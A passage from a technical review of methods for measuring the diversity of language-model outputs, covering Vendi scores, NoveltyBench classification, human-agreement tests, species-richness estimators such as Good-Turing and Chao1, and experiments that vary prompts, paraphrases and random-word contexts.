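| Vendi score (order 1) | 2.00 | 2.56 |
| Vendi score, order 2 | 2.00 | 1.92 |
| Vendi score, infinite order | 2.00 | 1.43 |

Both rankings are valid. A low order is better for measuring how many different answers a model gives, and a high order is better for checking whether one answer dominates. *Cousins Of The Vendi Score* recommends orders between 0.1 and 0.5 for measuring diversity and infinite order for detecting duplicates.

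The choice of measure can reverse a comparison between models. Friedman and Dieng scored 2,500 molecules from each of several generative models. Average dissimilarity ranked a hidden Markov model among the most diverse, while the Vendi score ranked it last. The model's molecules had little in common on average, but many formed clusters of exact or near copies.

The Vendi score depends on sample size. If every pair of outputs has a similarity of 0.8, ten outputs score 2.38 and fifty score 3.52. Random noise also scores high, so Friedman and Dieng advise using the score alongside a measure of quality. Faults in the similarity function affect the score too. In one of Friedman and Dieng's experiments, five human captions of the same image scored 4.88 out of a possible 5. The similarity function compared n-grams, so this result shows that people worded their captions differently, not that they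 described different things. When the outputs come from several prompts, the score also mixes differences between prompts with the model's own variation. Jalali, Ospanov and colleagues (2026) try to separate the two in *Conditional Vendi Score*.

Measures also differ on whether exact repeats matter. PLDiv, the measure that Ba and colleagues propose, connects all outputs in the embedding space by the shortest possible network of lines. It squares the length $w$ of each line and takes a quarter of the total:

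$$\text{PLDiv} = \frac{1}{4} \sum_{e} w(e)^2$$

An exact copy adds a line of length zero, so it doesn't change the score. If different classes are one unit apart, the two sets of ten score 0.25 and 0.75, regardless of class size. The score is therefore suitable for studying which answers appear, but not how often they appear.

### Sorting outputs into classes

NoveltyBench's classifier counts two outputs as different if a user who has seen one would probably benefit from seeing the other. Two stories with the same plot but different character names therefore count as one answer.

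Zhang and colleagues applied this rule by hand to 1,100 pairs of model outputs. They trained a small language model, DeBERTa, on 1,000 of the pairs and tested it on the other 100, where it agreed with the human labels 79% of the time. With only 100 test pairs, the 95% confidence interval is about 70% to 86%. Zhang and colleagues give the accuracy as 71% in an appendix and don't explain the difference. They also don't report how often two annotators agreed, so it is unclear how much better a classifier could do.

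The software sorts the outputs into classes, starting with a class for the first output. It compares each later output with one randomly chosen member of every existing class. If the classifier finds a match, the output joins the first matching class. Otherwise, the output starts a new class. The score, *distinct*, is the final number of classes.

The order of the outputs can change the number of classes. For example, a classifier might match "Time is a river that steals our years" with both "Time is a river" and "Time is a thief", but not match the two shorter sentences with each other. If the shorter sentences come first, they form two classes, and the longer sentence joins one of them. If the longer sentence comes first, followed by "Time is a river", those two form one class. "Time is a thief" then joins that class if the software happens to compare it with the longer sentence, but starts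 a second class if it is compared with "Time is a river".

Classification errors push the count toward the middle of the scale. Suppose the classifier independently mislabels one comparison in five, whether the two answers match or differ. A model that gives the same answer ten times would then score about 2.0 on average instead of 1, and one that gives ten different answers would score about 5.5 instead of 10. Errors change the diverse model's score more because a new answer is counted as new only if the classifier doesn't falsely match it with any existing class. With five classes, the chance of that is only 33%. Real errors are probably less uniform. Claude 3.5 Sonnet averaged 1.76 in NoveltyBench, which suggests that the classifier separates near-identical answers less often than one time in five.

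NoveltyBench's utility score is a weighted average. Let $u_i$ be the rated quality of output $i$, and let $d_i$ be 1 if that output opens a new class and 0 if it is a repeat:

$$U = \frac{\sum_{i=1}^{k} p^{\,i-1}\, d_i\, u_i}{\sum_{i=1}^{k} p^{\,i-1}}$$

Here $p$, the chance that the user asks for another answer, is 0.8. The ratings come from a *reward model*, a model trained to score answers, and its scores are converted to a scale from 1 to 10.

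With ten draws, a model that repeats one perfect answer scores 2.24, only slightly below Claude 3.5 Sonnet's 2.36. The utility also depends on the order of the outputs. If the two classes of five contain only answers of quality 8, the utility is 3.23 when the second class first appears on the second draw and 2.38 when it first appears on the sixth. Averaging over many random orders of the same outputs would remove this noise.

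### How well automatic measures match people's judgments

Tevet and Berant (2020), in *Evaluating the Evaluation of Diversity in Natural Language Generation*, designed a test that separates diversity of content from diversity of wording. Crowd workers each wrote five answers to a prompt, making the content as different as possible. Each worker then chose one of these answers and rephrased it five times. A good measure of content diversity should score the different answers higher than the rephrasings.

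Tevet and Berant ran the test on story endings, replies to online comments and completions of three-word openings. With the best possible cutoff, distinct-n sorted 67% to 77% of the sets correctly, compared with 50% for guessing. Sentence embeddings reached 79% to 90%, and average human ratings 81% to 95%. People did better than every automatic measure on all three tasks, but they beat embeddings by only two percentage points on replies to comments.

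In another test, on model outputs sampled at temperatures from 0.2 to 1.2, distinct-n followed temperature more closely than human ratings did. Tevet and Berant took this as a sign that temperature mainly changes surface form. So a measure can follow temperature closely and still be a poor measure of content diversity.

Newer methods don't always outperform these older embeddings. *I've Seen How This Goes* (2026) measures diversity using the probability a language model assigns to each output, given the earlier ones. On the same kind of test, this measure's accuracy was 3.7% to 21.0% below that of the old sentence embeddings. Ba and colleagues retested several measures on Tevet and Berant's data with five embedding models, some of them recent. PLDiv matched human ratings less well on story endings than on the other tasks. Exact duplicates appeared in 58.1% of the story sets, and people's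 ratings depended strongly on how many unique endings a set contained.

Human raters also need careful instructions. In Tevet and Berant's pilot experiments, raters gave low diversity scores to varied sets of poor quality, so the researchers then had raters score quality separately and told them to ignore it when judging diversity. Raters in the pilots also struggled with sets of more than ten outputs.

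### Why the right rule depends on the task

A rule for deciding whether two outputs are different can suit stories but make no sense for arithmetic. Jain, Lanchantin and colleagues (2026) distinguish eight kinds of task in *Task-Dependent Evaluation of LLM Output Homogenization* and say what makes two answers different in each.

| Task | Example | What counts as a difference |
|---|---|---|
| One correct answer | What is the largest Spanish-speaking country? | Nothing: answers should agree |
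| Many correct answers | Name one Spanish-speaking country. | Another correct answer |
| Random choice | Roll a six-sided die. | Another option |
| Problem with one solution | How many divisors does 196 have? | Another method |
| Open-ended problem or design | Design a comfortable, energy-saving room. | Another solution strategy |
| Encyclopedic question | Why is Isaac Newton famous? | Another factual perspective |
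| Creative writing | Tell me a riddle. | Other creative elements, such as plot or genre |
| Advice or opinion | What is a good Mother's Day gift? | Another viewpoint |

The argument for this approach is that a single measure treats all variation alike. If a model is asked for the largest Spanish-speaking country and gives two different answers, at least one is wrong. If it is asked for the divisors of 196, its answer should stay the same, but its method may vary. An embedding score can't handle both cases unless someone specifies which part of the text to compare.

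A *model judge* can take such instructions. The investigator shows a language model two outputs and the rule for that kind of task, then asks whether the outputs differ. Jain and colleagues tested three judges on 105 pairs of GPT-4o responses, which eleven people had labeled using only a general definition of a meaningful difference. They left out problems with one solution because the annotators weren't trained in mathematics. The table shows how closely each measure correlated with the annotators' majority vote, for all seven remaining tasks and for three separately.

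| Measure | All tasks | Many correct answers | Creative writing | Advice or opinion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vocabulary overlap | 0.63 | 0.51 | 0.70 | 0.69 |
| Embeddings | 0.78 | 0.82 | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| NoveltyBench classifier | 0.60 | 0.13 | 0.66 | 0.51 |
| GPT-4o as judge | 0.90 | 1.00 | 0.74 | 1.00 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash as judge | 0.92 | 1.00 | 0.67 | 1.00 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet as judge | 0.94 | 1.00 | 0.87 | 1.00 |

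The judges did best overall, but each task had only 15 pairs, so the perfect scores are weaker evidence than they seem. Two of the three judges did worse than embeddings on creative writing, where people most want diversity. The researchers also gave the judges the correct task category, which a model would first have to identify in ordinary use. The commercial models identified it correctly for 82% to 86% of prompts, but two small open models did so for only about half.

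The categories may be useful mainly for telling an automatic judge what people already look for. A separate group of eleven people labeled the same pairs using the task-specific rules, and their majority votes correlated at 0.90 with those of the people who had only the general definition. People therefore seem to adjust their standards to the task without being told to.

Even within one category, users want different things. Under NoveltyBench's rule, the stories about Joe and Fido from Reif and colleagues' interviews would count as different because their plots differ. That suits a reader who wants a new plot, but someone generating training data may also need different names. Task-specific rules also make averages across tasks hard to interpret, because three ways to solve an equation and three capital cities don't represent the same amount of diversity.

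### Choosing and checking a measure

Before sampling, the investigator should write down what would make two outputs different for the intended user. If the concern is stock phrases, the wording measures are enough. If one feature of each answer matters, such as what a metaphor compares time to, sorting by that feature is the clearest method, and the results should include the number of classes, the effective number of classes and the share of the largest class. For stories and other long texts, a model judge with a written rule is a reasonable choice. Embedding similarity is an alternative that takes less compute, if there is a matched baseline.

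Researchers should then test the measure on the outputs it will score. At least two people should label a sample of pairs from the study's own prompts without seeing the automatic scores. How often they agree shows how clear the rule is. Researchers should report wrong splits and wrong merges separately, because splitting one answer into two raises the count and merging two different answers lowers it. A hundred pairs are enough to identify a bad measure but not to choose between two good ones, because an accuracy near 80% would be uncertain by about eight percentage points either way.

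Tevet and Berant's design is a useful second check. The investigator writes five different answers to a prompt and five paraphrases of one answer, all about the same length, and checks that the measure scores the different answers clearly higher. Length also matters in the real data, because longer texts have more details that can differ and more stock phrases that can repeat. If one model writes 50 words and another 500, the investigator can request a fixed length, but this changes the prompt, so every model in the comparison must get the same request.

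## Estimating what the samples have not shown

The number of classes in a sample grows with the number of draws, because each draw is another chance to find a rare class. Ecologists have the same problem when they count species. *Models and estimators linking individual-based and sample-based rarefaction, extrapolation and comparison* (Colwell, Chao and colleagues, 2012) notes that a species count is usually too low because surveys miss many rare species, and that the count depends on the number of individuals surveyed. Its methods also apply to language models, with output classes as the species and outputs as the individuals.

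### Equal sample size and equal coverage

Raw species counts can mislead when samples differ in size. *Coverage-based rarefaction and extrapolation* (Chao and Jost, 2012) reproduces beetle counts in which a sample from young forest contained 140 species among 976 beetles, and a sample from old forest contained 112 species among 237 beetles. The young-forest sample is about four times as large, and *rarefaction* removes this advantage by calculating how many species a smaller random subsample would contain. A random 237 of the 976 young-forest beetles would include about 70 species on average, so the old forest is clearly richer at equal sample size.

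Samples of equal size are easy to draw from two language models, but they aren't always equally complete. Suppose model A produces ten metaphors with equal probability, while model B produces one metaphor half the time and divides the other half evenly among 100 rare ones. *Coverage* is the share of a model's probability that falls on classes (here, metaphors) already in the sample.

| Draws | Model A: expected metaphors | Model A: coverage | Model B: expected metaphors | Model B: coverage |
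|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 6.5 | 65% | 5.9 | 52% |
| 50 | 9.9 | 99% | 23.2 | 61% |
| 72 | 10.0 | over 99% | 31.3 | 65% |

With ten draws each, model A appears slightly more diverse, although model B has ten times as many metaphors. At an equal coverage of 65%, 10 draws from model A yield 6.5 metaphors and 72 draws from model B yield 31.3. Equal sample sizes tend to understate the diversity of a model with many rare answers, because its sample is less complete. Chao and Jost report that rarefying to equal coverage gives less biased comparisons than rarefying to equal size and finds the correct ranking with less sampling.

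### The probability of something new

Coverage in the table comes from known probabilities, which a real investigator doesn't have. However, the sample contains evidence about what is missing. Suppose 50 independent draws give these metaphors for time: river 30 times, thief 10, weaver 5, candle 2, and debt, staircase and cat once each.

Set aside each output in turn and check whether its metaphor appears among the other 49. It is absent only for the debt, the staircase and the cat. Three of the 50 outputs would therefore have been new, which suggests that the next output has about a 6% chance of being new. This is the *Good-Turing estimate* of the unseen probability:

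$$\hat{M} = \frac{f_1}{n}$$

Here $f_1$ is the number of classes that appear exactly once and $n$ is the number of draws. The algebra confirms the reasoning. A class with probability $p_c$ stays unseen through $n$ independent draws with probability $(1-p_c)^n$, so the expected unseen probability is

$$E[M_n] = \sum_c p_c (1-p_c)^n$$

The same class appears exactly once with probability $n p_c (1-p_c)^{n-1}$. Adding this up over all classes and dividing by $n$ gives

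$$\frac{E[f_1]}{n} = \sum_c p_c (1-p_c)^{n-1} = E[M_{n-1}]$$

On average, the estimate is therefore exactly right for a sample with one fewer draw and slightly too high for the actual sample. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) quotes a result that the average excess is at most $1/n$, or two percentage points here. The derivation requires independent draws from one distribution, but it assumes nothing about how many classes exist or how common they are. *Forking* (2026), a paper on overfitting, states the identity for a single fixed context and adds that pooling contexts requires a model of how often each one occurs.

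An unseen probability of 6% means an estimated coverage of 94%. Chao and Jost's refined formula also uses $f_2$, the number of classes seen exactly twice:

$$\hat{C} = 1 - \frac{(n-1)\,f_1^2}{n\,\bigl(2f_2 + (n-1)\,f_1\bigr)}$$

For the metaphors it gives 94.1%, so the refinement hardly matters here.

The 6% is an estimate of the combined probability of all unseen metaphors, which could be three with a probability of 2% each or 600 with 0.01% each. The estimate is also imprecise. Another 50 draws could easily contain one or five metaphors that appear only once, instead of three, which would change it to 2% or 10%. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* gives an error bound that holds for every possible distribution, but at 95% confidence it allows an error of 74 percentage points with 50 draws, which is too large to be useful, and still allows about five points with 10,000 draws.

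Typical errors are much smaller than this worst case. *Conformal Prediction Beyond the Seen* (2025) tested the Good-Turing estimate on two artificial distributions, one uniform and one with steadily rarer classes. The estimate stayed close to the true value and varied less as the sample grew. It is also hard to improve on. *How Much is Unseen Depends Chiefly on Information About the Seen* (Lee and Böhme, 2024) used a genetic algorithm to search for better estimators, and those it found had a mean squared error roughly 80% of Good-Turing's.

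### How many classes are missing

Estimating the number of unseen classes is harder, because very rare classes leave almost no trace in the sample. The usual estimator, *Chao1*, adds an estimate of the unseen classes to the number seen, $S_{\text{obs}}$:

$$\hat{S} = S_{\text{obs}} + \frac{f_1^2}{2f_2}$$

Let $f_0$ be the number of unseen classes. The expected values of $f_0$, $f_1$ and $f_2$ are all sums over the same classes, and the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality connects them:

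$$E[f_0] \geq \frac{n-1}{n} \cdot \frac{E[f_1]^2}{2\,E[f_2]}$$

Chao1 estimates the number of unseen classes as f₁²/(2f₂), where f₁ is the number of classes that appear exactly once in the sample and f₂ is the number that appear exactly twice. This plain form omits a factor of (n − 1)/n, which is close to 1 when the number of outputs, n, is large. With that factor included and expected counts in place of observed ones, the formula is exact if all classes are equally likely. If some classes are much rarer than others, there can be far more unseen classes than the formula gives, so Chao1 estimates a minimum. It assumes that the outputs are drawn independently from one distribution and sorted into classes correctly.

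For the metaphors, the plain form gives $7 + 9/2 = 11.5$ classes. A bias-corrected form, which also works when no class appears twice, gives 8.5:

$$\hat{S}_{\text{bc}} = S_{\text{obs}} + \frac{f_1(f_1-1)}{2(f_2+1)} = 7 + \frac{3 \times 2}{2 \times 2} = 8.5$$

One formula therefore gives an estimated minimum of about two unseen metaphors, and the other gives four or five. Both estimates depend on three classes seen once and one seen twice, so changing a single output can change them a lot.

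| Change to the sample | Classes seen | Good-Turing | Chao1, plain | Chao1, bias-corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7 | 6% | 11.5 | 8.5 |
| One river becomes a new metaphor | 8 | 8% | 16 | 11 |
| One river becomes a third candle | 7 | 6% | undefined | 10 |
| The cat becomes a second staircase | 6 | 2% | 6.25 | 6 |

An unlucky sample can put the estimated minimum above the true number of classes. With so few sightings of rare classes, the estimate is better evidence that the sample missed some classes than of how many it missed.

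*Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* (McCabe, Melamed and colleagues, 2025) gets a class count another way, by dividing the number of classes seen by the estimated coverage. This gives $7/0.94$, or about 7.4. The paper defines coverage as the share of classes seen, not their share of the probability. The two are equal only if seen and unseen classes are equally likely on average. Unseen classes are usually rarer, so the count tends to be too low.

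Predicting what further sampling would find is a more limited task, and there is a famous example from the 1940s. Orlitsky, Suresh and Wu (2016), in *Estimating the number of unseen species*, retell how the naturalist Corbet trapped butterflies in Malaya for two years and asked the statistician R. A. Fisher how many new species another two years would bring. Good and Toulmin later proposed an estimate for $t$ times as many additional draws:

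$$\hat{U} = f_1 t - f_2 t^2 + f_3 t^3 - f_4 t^4 + \dots$$

With $t = 1$, Corbet's counts give $118 - 74 + 44 - 24 + \dots = 75$ new species. For the metaphors, the formula predicts one new class in the next 50 draws, but this prediction is very noisy. The 30 rivers contribute $-1$ to the sum, and 31 would contribute $+1$, although one more river provides almost no evidence about unseen metaphors.

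When $t$ is greater than 1, the powers of $t$ make the formula unstable. Orlitsky and colleagues found smoothed versions that work for larger $t$ and proved that the largest usable $t$ grows only with the logarithm of the sample size. Increasing a sample from 50 to 5,000 draws therefore only about doubles the largest usable $t$.

### When one particular answer never appears

Sometimes the question is about one specific answer, such as whether a model ever compares time to a clock. If the true probability is $p$, the chance of no clocks in $n$ independent draws is $(1-p)^n$. The largest $p$ for which this chance is still at least 5% is the upper limit at 95% confidence:

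$$p_{\max} = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

| Draws without a clock | Highest probability still compatible at 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 10 | 25.9% |
| 50 | 5.8% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 500 | 0.60% |
| 1,000 | 0.30% |
| 3,000 | 0.10% |

If no clock appears in 50 draws, the model could therefore still use one in about 1 in 17 answers (5.8%). Halving this upper limit takes twice as many draws. The limit applies only to a single answer chosen in advance. If ten different metaphors each had a probability of 5.8%, 50 draws would miss at least one of them about 40% of the time.

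Plain sampling becomes impractical for very rare answers, because an answer with probability $p$ is expected to appear only $np$ times in $n$ samples. Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, estimate the probability of rare behaviors, such as extremely long outputs, by generating prompts in stages, each closer to the behavior, and multiplying the estimated probabilities of the stages. Their method varies the prompt and always takes the most likely token, so it doesn't measure how often one fixed prompt gives a rare answer. If the model's token probabilities are available, an investigator can calculate the probability of a specific unseen text directly.

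### From richness to dominance

Hill numbers are a family of diversity measures that includes both the count of classes and the effective number. *An information-geometric framework for mapping maximum potential biodiversity* (2026) gives the formula for order $q$:

$$D_q = \left(\sum_c p_c^q\right)^{1/(1-q)}$$

The Hill number of order 0 is *richness*, the number of classes. Order 1, taken as a limit, is the effective number of classes calculated from Shannon entropy. Order 2 is the inverse Simpson index, $1/\sum_c p_c^2$, and infinite order is one divided by the share of the largest class. Vendi scores of different orders apply the same formula to eigenvalues, and for both measures higher orders give more weight to common classes.

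The table compares the metaphor sample with an invented sample from another model, in which three metaphors appear 17, 17 and 16 times.

| Order | What it measures | Metaphor sample | Three even metaphors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Richness | 7 | 3 |
| 1 | Shannon effective number | 3.39 | 3.00 |
| 2 | Simpson effective number | 2.42 | 3.00 |
| Infinite | Dominance of the largest class | 1.67 | 2.94 |

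The first model scores higher at orders 0 and 1, and the second scores higher at order 2 and above. The first produces more distinct metaphors, but two of its answers are more likely to match than two of the second model's. Two answers drawn at random from the first model's sample match 41% of the time, the same rate as if it used about 2.4 metaphors equally often.

Low orders are also more sensitive to unseen classes. McCabe and colleagues tested this with five open models and only ten answers per question, using entropies from 100 answers as the reference. Entropy calculated directly from the ten answers was too low on average. The Chao-Shen estimator, which they use as a baseline, corrects for this by multiplying every observed share $\hat{p}_c$ by the estimated coverage and dividing each term by the chance of seeing that class at all:

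$$\hat{H} = -\sum_c \frac{\hat{C}\hat{p}_c \ln(\hat{C}\hat{p}_c)}{1-(1-\hat{C}\hat{p}_c)^n}$$

For the metaphors, the correction raises the Shannon effective number from 3.4 to 3.9 and richness from 7 to 8.5 or 11.5. The equivalent correction at order 2, which counts matching pairs without pairing an output with itself, raises the result only from 2.42 to 2.49. The order 2 figure changes least, so it is the most reliable of the three in a small sample, but it is also the least informative about rare answers.

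*Richness Is Not Evenness* (Srivastava, 2026) reports a real case in which Hill numbers of different orders changed in opposite directions. Srivastava repeatedly trained the small model GPT-2 on its own output, for nine generations. In samples of 13,000 words, the last generation used 24% fewer different words than the original model. Yet its *collision entropy*, the base-2 logarithm of the order 2 Hill number, was 0.91 bits higher, which means that the Hill number nearly doubled. The model had lost rare words, but common ones had become less dominant. In longer samples, the share of "the" fell from 4.9% to 1.8%.

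The conclusion also depended on sample size. In samples of up to 1,000 words, the last generation used more distinct words than the original, and the loss of diversity appeared only in longer samples. The model had become much worse at predicting human text, so its higher collision entropy was not a sign of improvement. These results are for words, but the same disagreement can arise when counting ideas or any other class. Srivastava recommends reporting entropies at several orders, with the sample size and a separate measure of quality.

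### An application to factual claims

In *What and Whose Knowledge?*, Wright, Masud and colleagues (2025) used coverage and Hill numbers to measure how many different claims models make about a topic. They tested 27 models from the Llama, Gemma, Qwen and OpenAI families on 155 topics, using the same 200 prompt templates (such as a request for an essay) for each topic. Each model answered with and without retrieved web text, giving 1.7 million responses in total. Llama 3.1 70B split these into 70 million claims, and a smaller model grouped claims that entailed each other. For each topic, the researchers cut every model's sample down to match the lowest coverage of any model, then calculated the order 1 Hill number.

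Newer models generally made more diverse claims than older ones, except in the Qwen family. Adding web text raised the effective number by about 657, from a baseline of about 940. Compared with medium-sized models, small models scored about 219 higher and large models about 186 lower. GPT-5 had the highest average of any model, 2,621, but the top 40 Google results for each topic reached 3,110. The search sample often had lower coverage than the models' samples, so the true gap is probably larger.

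These results describe diversity pooled over 200 prompts, not the variety of answers to any one of them. The coverage estimates are less certain than the size of the dataset suggests, because each response contains about 40 claims on average and claims from the same essay aren't independent. A model judge also found that 13.79% of the ungrouped claims it checked belonged in an existing group. Such errors count repeated claims as if they had appeared only once, and if newer models word the same claim in more ways, this could account for part of the increase.

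The trend also depends on how diversity is measured. When Wright and colleagues scored the same responses by average embedding similarity, they found little change over time for most models and no effect of model size or web text. They consider embeddings too coarse for this purpose because contradictory claims can score as nearly identical. *On Epistemic Diversity in Large Language Models* (Kirsten, Krämer and Zafar, 2026) examines two domains and finds that frontier models often reduce a large set of valid answers to a few standard ones. This is compatible with an upward trend, since a model can produce more diverse answers than its predecessors and still leave out most valid ones.

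### When the estimates break down

Misclassification distorts these estimates most when the classifier mistakes a common answer for a new one. Suppose a model has only four metaphors, all common, and the classifier wrongly assigns 2% of the model's outputs each to a new class. The Good-Turing estimate then stays near 2% however many outputs the investigator draws. The bias-corrected Chao1 estimate grows from 5 classes with 50 draws to 59 with 500 and 5,054 with 5,000.

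Biologists have the same problem when DNA sequencing errors look like new species. Chiu and Chao, in *Estimating and comparing microbial diversity in the presence of sequencing errors*, replace the observed number of species seen only once with an estimate. A simpler check for language models is to read every output that is alone in its class or shares it with only one other. There are usually few of these outputs, and they determine both estimates.

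Dependent draws can bias the estimates in either direction. A model that writes its answers as one list may avoid repeating itself, so too many answers appear only once. In *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models*, Spangher, Ho and colleagues (2026) used bias-corrected Chao1 to estimate how many useful prompt fragments their search had missed, and acknowledge that fragments generated in one batch aren't fully independent. Shared random numbers have the opposite effect because they produce repeats. Srivastava describes a case in which vLLM, a program for running language models, used the same random draws for different requests. The resulting text rapidly lost vocabulary, and changing the seeds removed the rapid loss.

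When decoding is truncated, the estimates describe the truncated distribution, not the model's full one. Suppose a model has 100 equally likely one-token answers and the decoder keeps only 20. After 100 draws, the expected unseen probability is about 0.6%, which is correct for this decoder. But the decoder has removed 80% of the model's original probability, and drawing more samples will not reveal this loss.

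When the distribution of outputs has a very long tail, samples contain too few repeats for a reliable estimate of what is unseen. If all 50 outputs belong to different classes, the Good-Turing estimate of the unseen probability is 100%, plain Chao1 is undefined, and the bias-corrected form gives 1,275 classes. When every output is different, the bias-corrected estimate depends only on the sample size, so 500 outputs would give 125,250. Prompts that almost always produce a new answer, like some of those that Zhang, Xin and Zhong used, can easily yield samples of ten or twenty with no repeats.

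In such cases, the estimate should cover only the repertoire of classes whose probability meets a stated threshold. Estimating the total number of classes is less realistic because, as Orlitsky and colleagues point out, statistical models for that problem assume a known minimum probability for every class, and a language model without truncation has no useful minimum. With a threshold of 1%, 299 independent draws give at least a 95% chance of seeing any particular class in the repertoire.

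## Varying the context while keeping the request

Even a perfect estimate of how often each answer appears applies only to the context that was sampled. To find out what the model would write in other contexts, an investigator has to change the context and keep the request the same.

### Setting up the comparison

The investigator keeps the request fixed and chooses one part of the context to vary, such as the system prompt or a sentence placed before the request. The decoding settings and the rule for sorting answers into classes also stay the same. Paraphrases are a partial exception to keeping the request fixed, because they change its wording and keep only its meaning.

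Separating a context's effect from chance requires several outputs from that context. Zhang, Xin and Zhong, for example, split 20 outputs among contexts in three ways: ten from each of two contexts, four from each of five, and two from each of ten.

The experiment also needs a control that repeats one of the new contexts unchanged. Suppose 100 calls, each with a different random word before the metaphor request, give more distinct metaphors than 100 calls with the plain request. If any added word makes the answers less predictable, 100 calls that all begin with "giggle" would give about as many. They would give fewer if the increase comes from different words leading to different metaphors. Repeating several of the words this way is safer, because "giggle" may be unusual. Every condition should have the same number of outputs.

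A shift between two contexts is hard to interpret without knowing how much the output varies when the context stays the same. Bhat, Browne and Bingemann (2025), in *Creativity Benchmark*, asked 16 models for advertising concepts for 100 brands, once as "ideas" and once as "wild ideas", with ten samples of each. They matched each idea with the most similar wild idea, and each wild idea with the most similar idea, and averaged the embedding distances. The averages ranged from 0.262 for GPT-3.5 Turbo to 0.474 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. But two batches of ordinary ideas would also be some distance apart, especially if the model's answers vary a lot. Gemini 2.5 Pro was one of the two most varied models when the prompt stayed the same, so part of its large shift may be random variation. Measuring the distance between two batches from the same prompt would have shown how much.

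Contexts differ in how much information they give about the answer. A paraphrase or a random word gives almost none about which metaphor to write, while a persona or an outline may nearly specify it. It is less surprising that the answers change when the contexts give more of this information.

### Paraphrases and requests for novelty

For NoveltyBench, Zhang, Diddee and colleagues compared four ways of getting eight answers to each of their 100 hand-written prompts, using Claude 3 Opus, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Pro.

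- **Resampling:** the same prompt each time, in a new conversation.
- **Paraphrasing:** a differently worded version of the prompt for each answer.
- **System prompt:** the same request after an instruction that calls the model "a producer of unique answers".
- **Regeneration:** a request for a different answer, with all earlier answers still in the conversation.

Eight of the researchers also answered every prompt, to give a human reference. Paraphrasing and the system prompt increased diversity only slightly. Regeneration increased it the most and roughly matched the human writers. With regeneration, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Pro also scored higher on utility than the writers did.

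Paraphrasing may have had a weak effect because a model's range of outputs is stable however the request is worded. Alternatively, the paraphrases may have been too similar to test this. Only a test with more varied wordings would show which explanation is right.

The system prompt tests something different, because all eight answers came from one new context. The prompt instructs the model to give each user a novel answer, but the model has no access to the answers other users received. The model can follow the instruction every time and still give everyone the same unusual answer.

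Requests for novelty work better on some tasks than others. For one experiment in *Language of Thought Shapes Output Diversity in Large Language Models*, the researchers asked models multiple-choice questions about values and scored the entropy of 15 answers on a scale from 0 to 100. Instructing the models to give novel responses raised the score from 40.0 to 52.7 for Qwen3-8B, but only from 52.3 to 54.7 for an 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek model. The options are already in the prompt, so a model can vary its answer just by picking another one, which may explain the larger effect on this task.

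In *Language Models are Lazy Poets*, Matthews and Hamilton (2026) varied both the wording and the subject in a much larger experiment. They paired 15 poetic forms with 248 topics, which gave 3,720 combinations. They had 19 models each write a prompt for every combination, so that no single wording would bias the results. Then 16 of those models each wrote a poem for every prompt, producing more than 1.1 million poems.

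The researchers compared poems by the same model on the same form and topic, measuring similarity as the share of their combined content words that appear in both. Haiku were the most alike, averaging 0.159, and couplets the least, averaging 0.082. Length could account for some of this difference. Two poems that share only the topic word score 1/19, or 0.053, if they are haiku with ten content words each, but 1/99, or 0.010, if they have fifty content words each.

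Some words and phrases stayed common even when the topic changed. Every model used the word "light" in more than 40% of its poems, GPT-OSS 20B used "quiet" in 66%, and the Ministral models began 16.8% of their poems with "in twilight's hush". But the same models used thousands of less common words. Even the model with the smallest rhyming vocabulary rhymed 3,794 different words.

Each model wrote about one poem per prompt, so the data can't show how many of the rare words came from the variety of topics and how many would have appeared in 70,000 poems from a single prompt.

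### Random words and strings

Agrawal and Goyal (2026), in *Addressing LLM Diversity by Infusing Random Concepts*, tested contexts unrelated to the request. They had a language model generate requests for ten-item lists, such as "Name 10 Olympic sports", and removed duplicates and poor requests by hand. They sent each of the remaining 100 requests 100 times. In one condition they sent the request alone, and in others they put a new random word or sentence before it on every run. The table shows the median number of different items across the 100 lists.

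| Model | Plain request | Random word | Random sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 18 | 35 | 31 |
| Nova Pro | 31 | 33 | 33 |
| Mistral Large | 21 | 26 | 28 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 16 | 18 | 17 |

Since each list has ten items, ten is the lowest score a model can get without repeating items within a list. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was close to that minimum in every condition. Gemma's increase was large, but most of the new items were rare. Gemma's average entropy rose from 3.85 to 4.16. If the unit is bits, that is equivalent to going from about 14 equally common items to about 18. Adding more random words didn't help. In a version of the test with ranked lists, Gemma gave 32 different items with one random word, 34 with five and 30 with ten.

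More variety isn't always an improvement. Some of the ranked-list requests, such as "Name 10 largest African countries by area", have one correct set of answers, so any country beyond those ten is a mistake. Random words raised Gemma's median from 22 to 32 items across all the ranked lists. Agrawal and Goyal noticed no drop in quality, but they didn't measure accuracy.

A random word may work by disturbing the model's probabilities in general or by making related items more likely. One of the published examples begins with the word "curl", which could easily lead a model to list curling as an Olympic sport. Meaningless strings such as "askfjiwubrc" would help to separate these explanations. Agrawal and Goyal tested such strings with Gemma, but all four results in their table match those for random words to two decimal places. That may be a copying error, so the test is weak evidence. They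 also used a different word in each of the 100 runs and drew only one list per word, so the experiment can't show whether the words had to vary.

*String Seed of Thought* (2026) proposes that the model write its own random string and then use it as a seed for the answer. The aim, according to the paper's subtitle, is "distribution-faithful and diverse generation". When Zhang, Xin and Zhong tested the method on NoveltyBench prompts, all four models gave fewer distinct answers, with GPT-5-mini falling from 15.25 to 4.74 in 20 draws.

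If the strings had not affected GPT-5-mini's answers, the count should have stayed near 15. The rest of the instruction, or the extra text before the answer, probably narrowed the distribution. Running the same instruction with one fixed string would test this. An entropy analysis of Qwen3-4B also showed that almost none of the variation in the strings carried over to the answers.

This result only partly contradicts the claim about diversity. For all four models, a model judge rated the poems from string seeds as more different from each other than plain samples, although embedding distance fell for three of the models. The comparison also didn't test the claim that the method is faithful to a distribution, because counting distinct answers can't show whether each one came up as often as it should. Testing that would require asking for draws with known probabilities, such as rolls of a fair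 die, and comparing the observed frequencies with those probabilities.

### The language of reasoning

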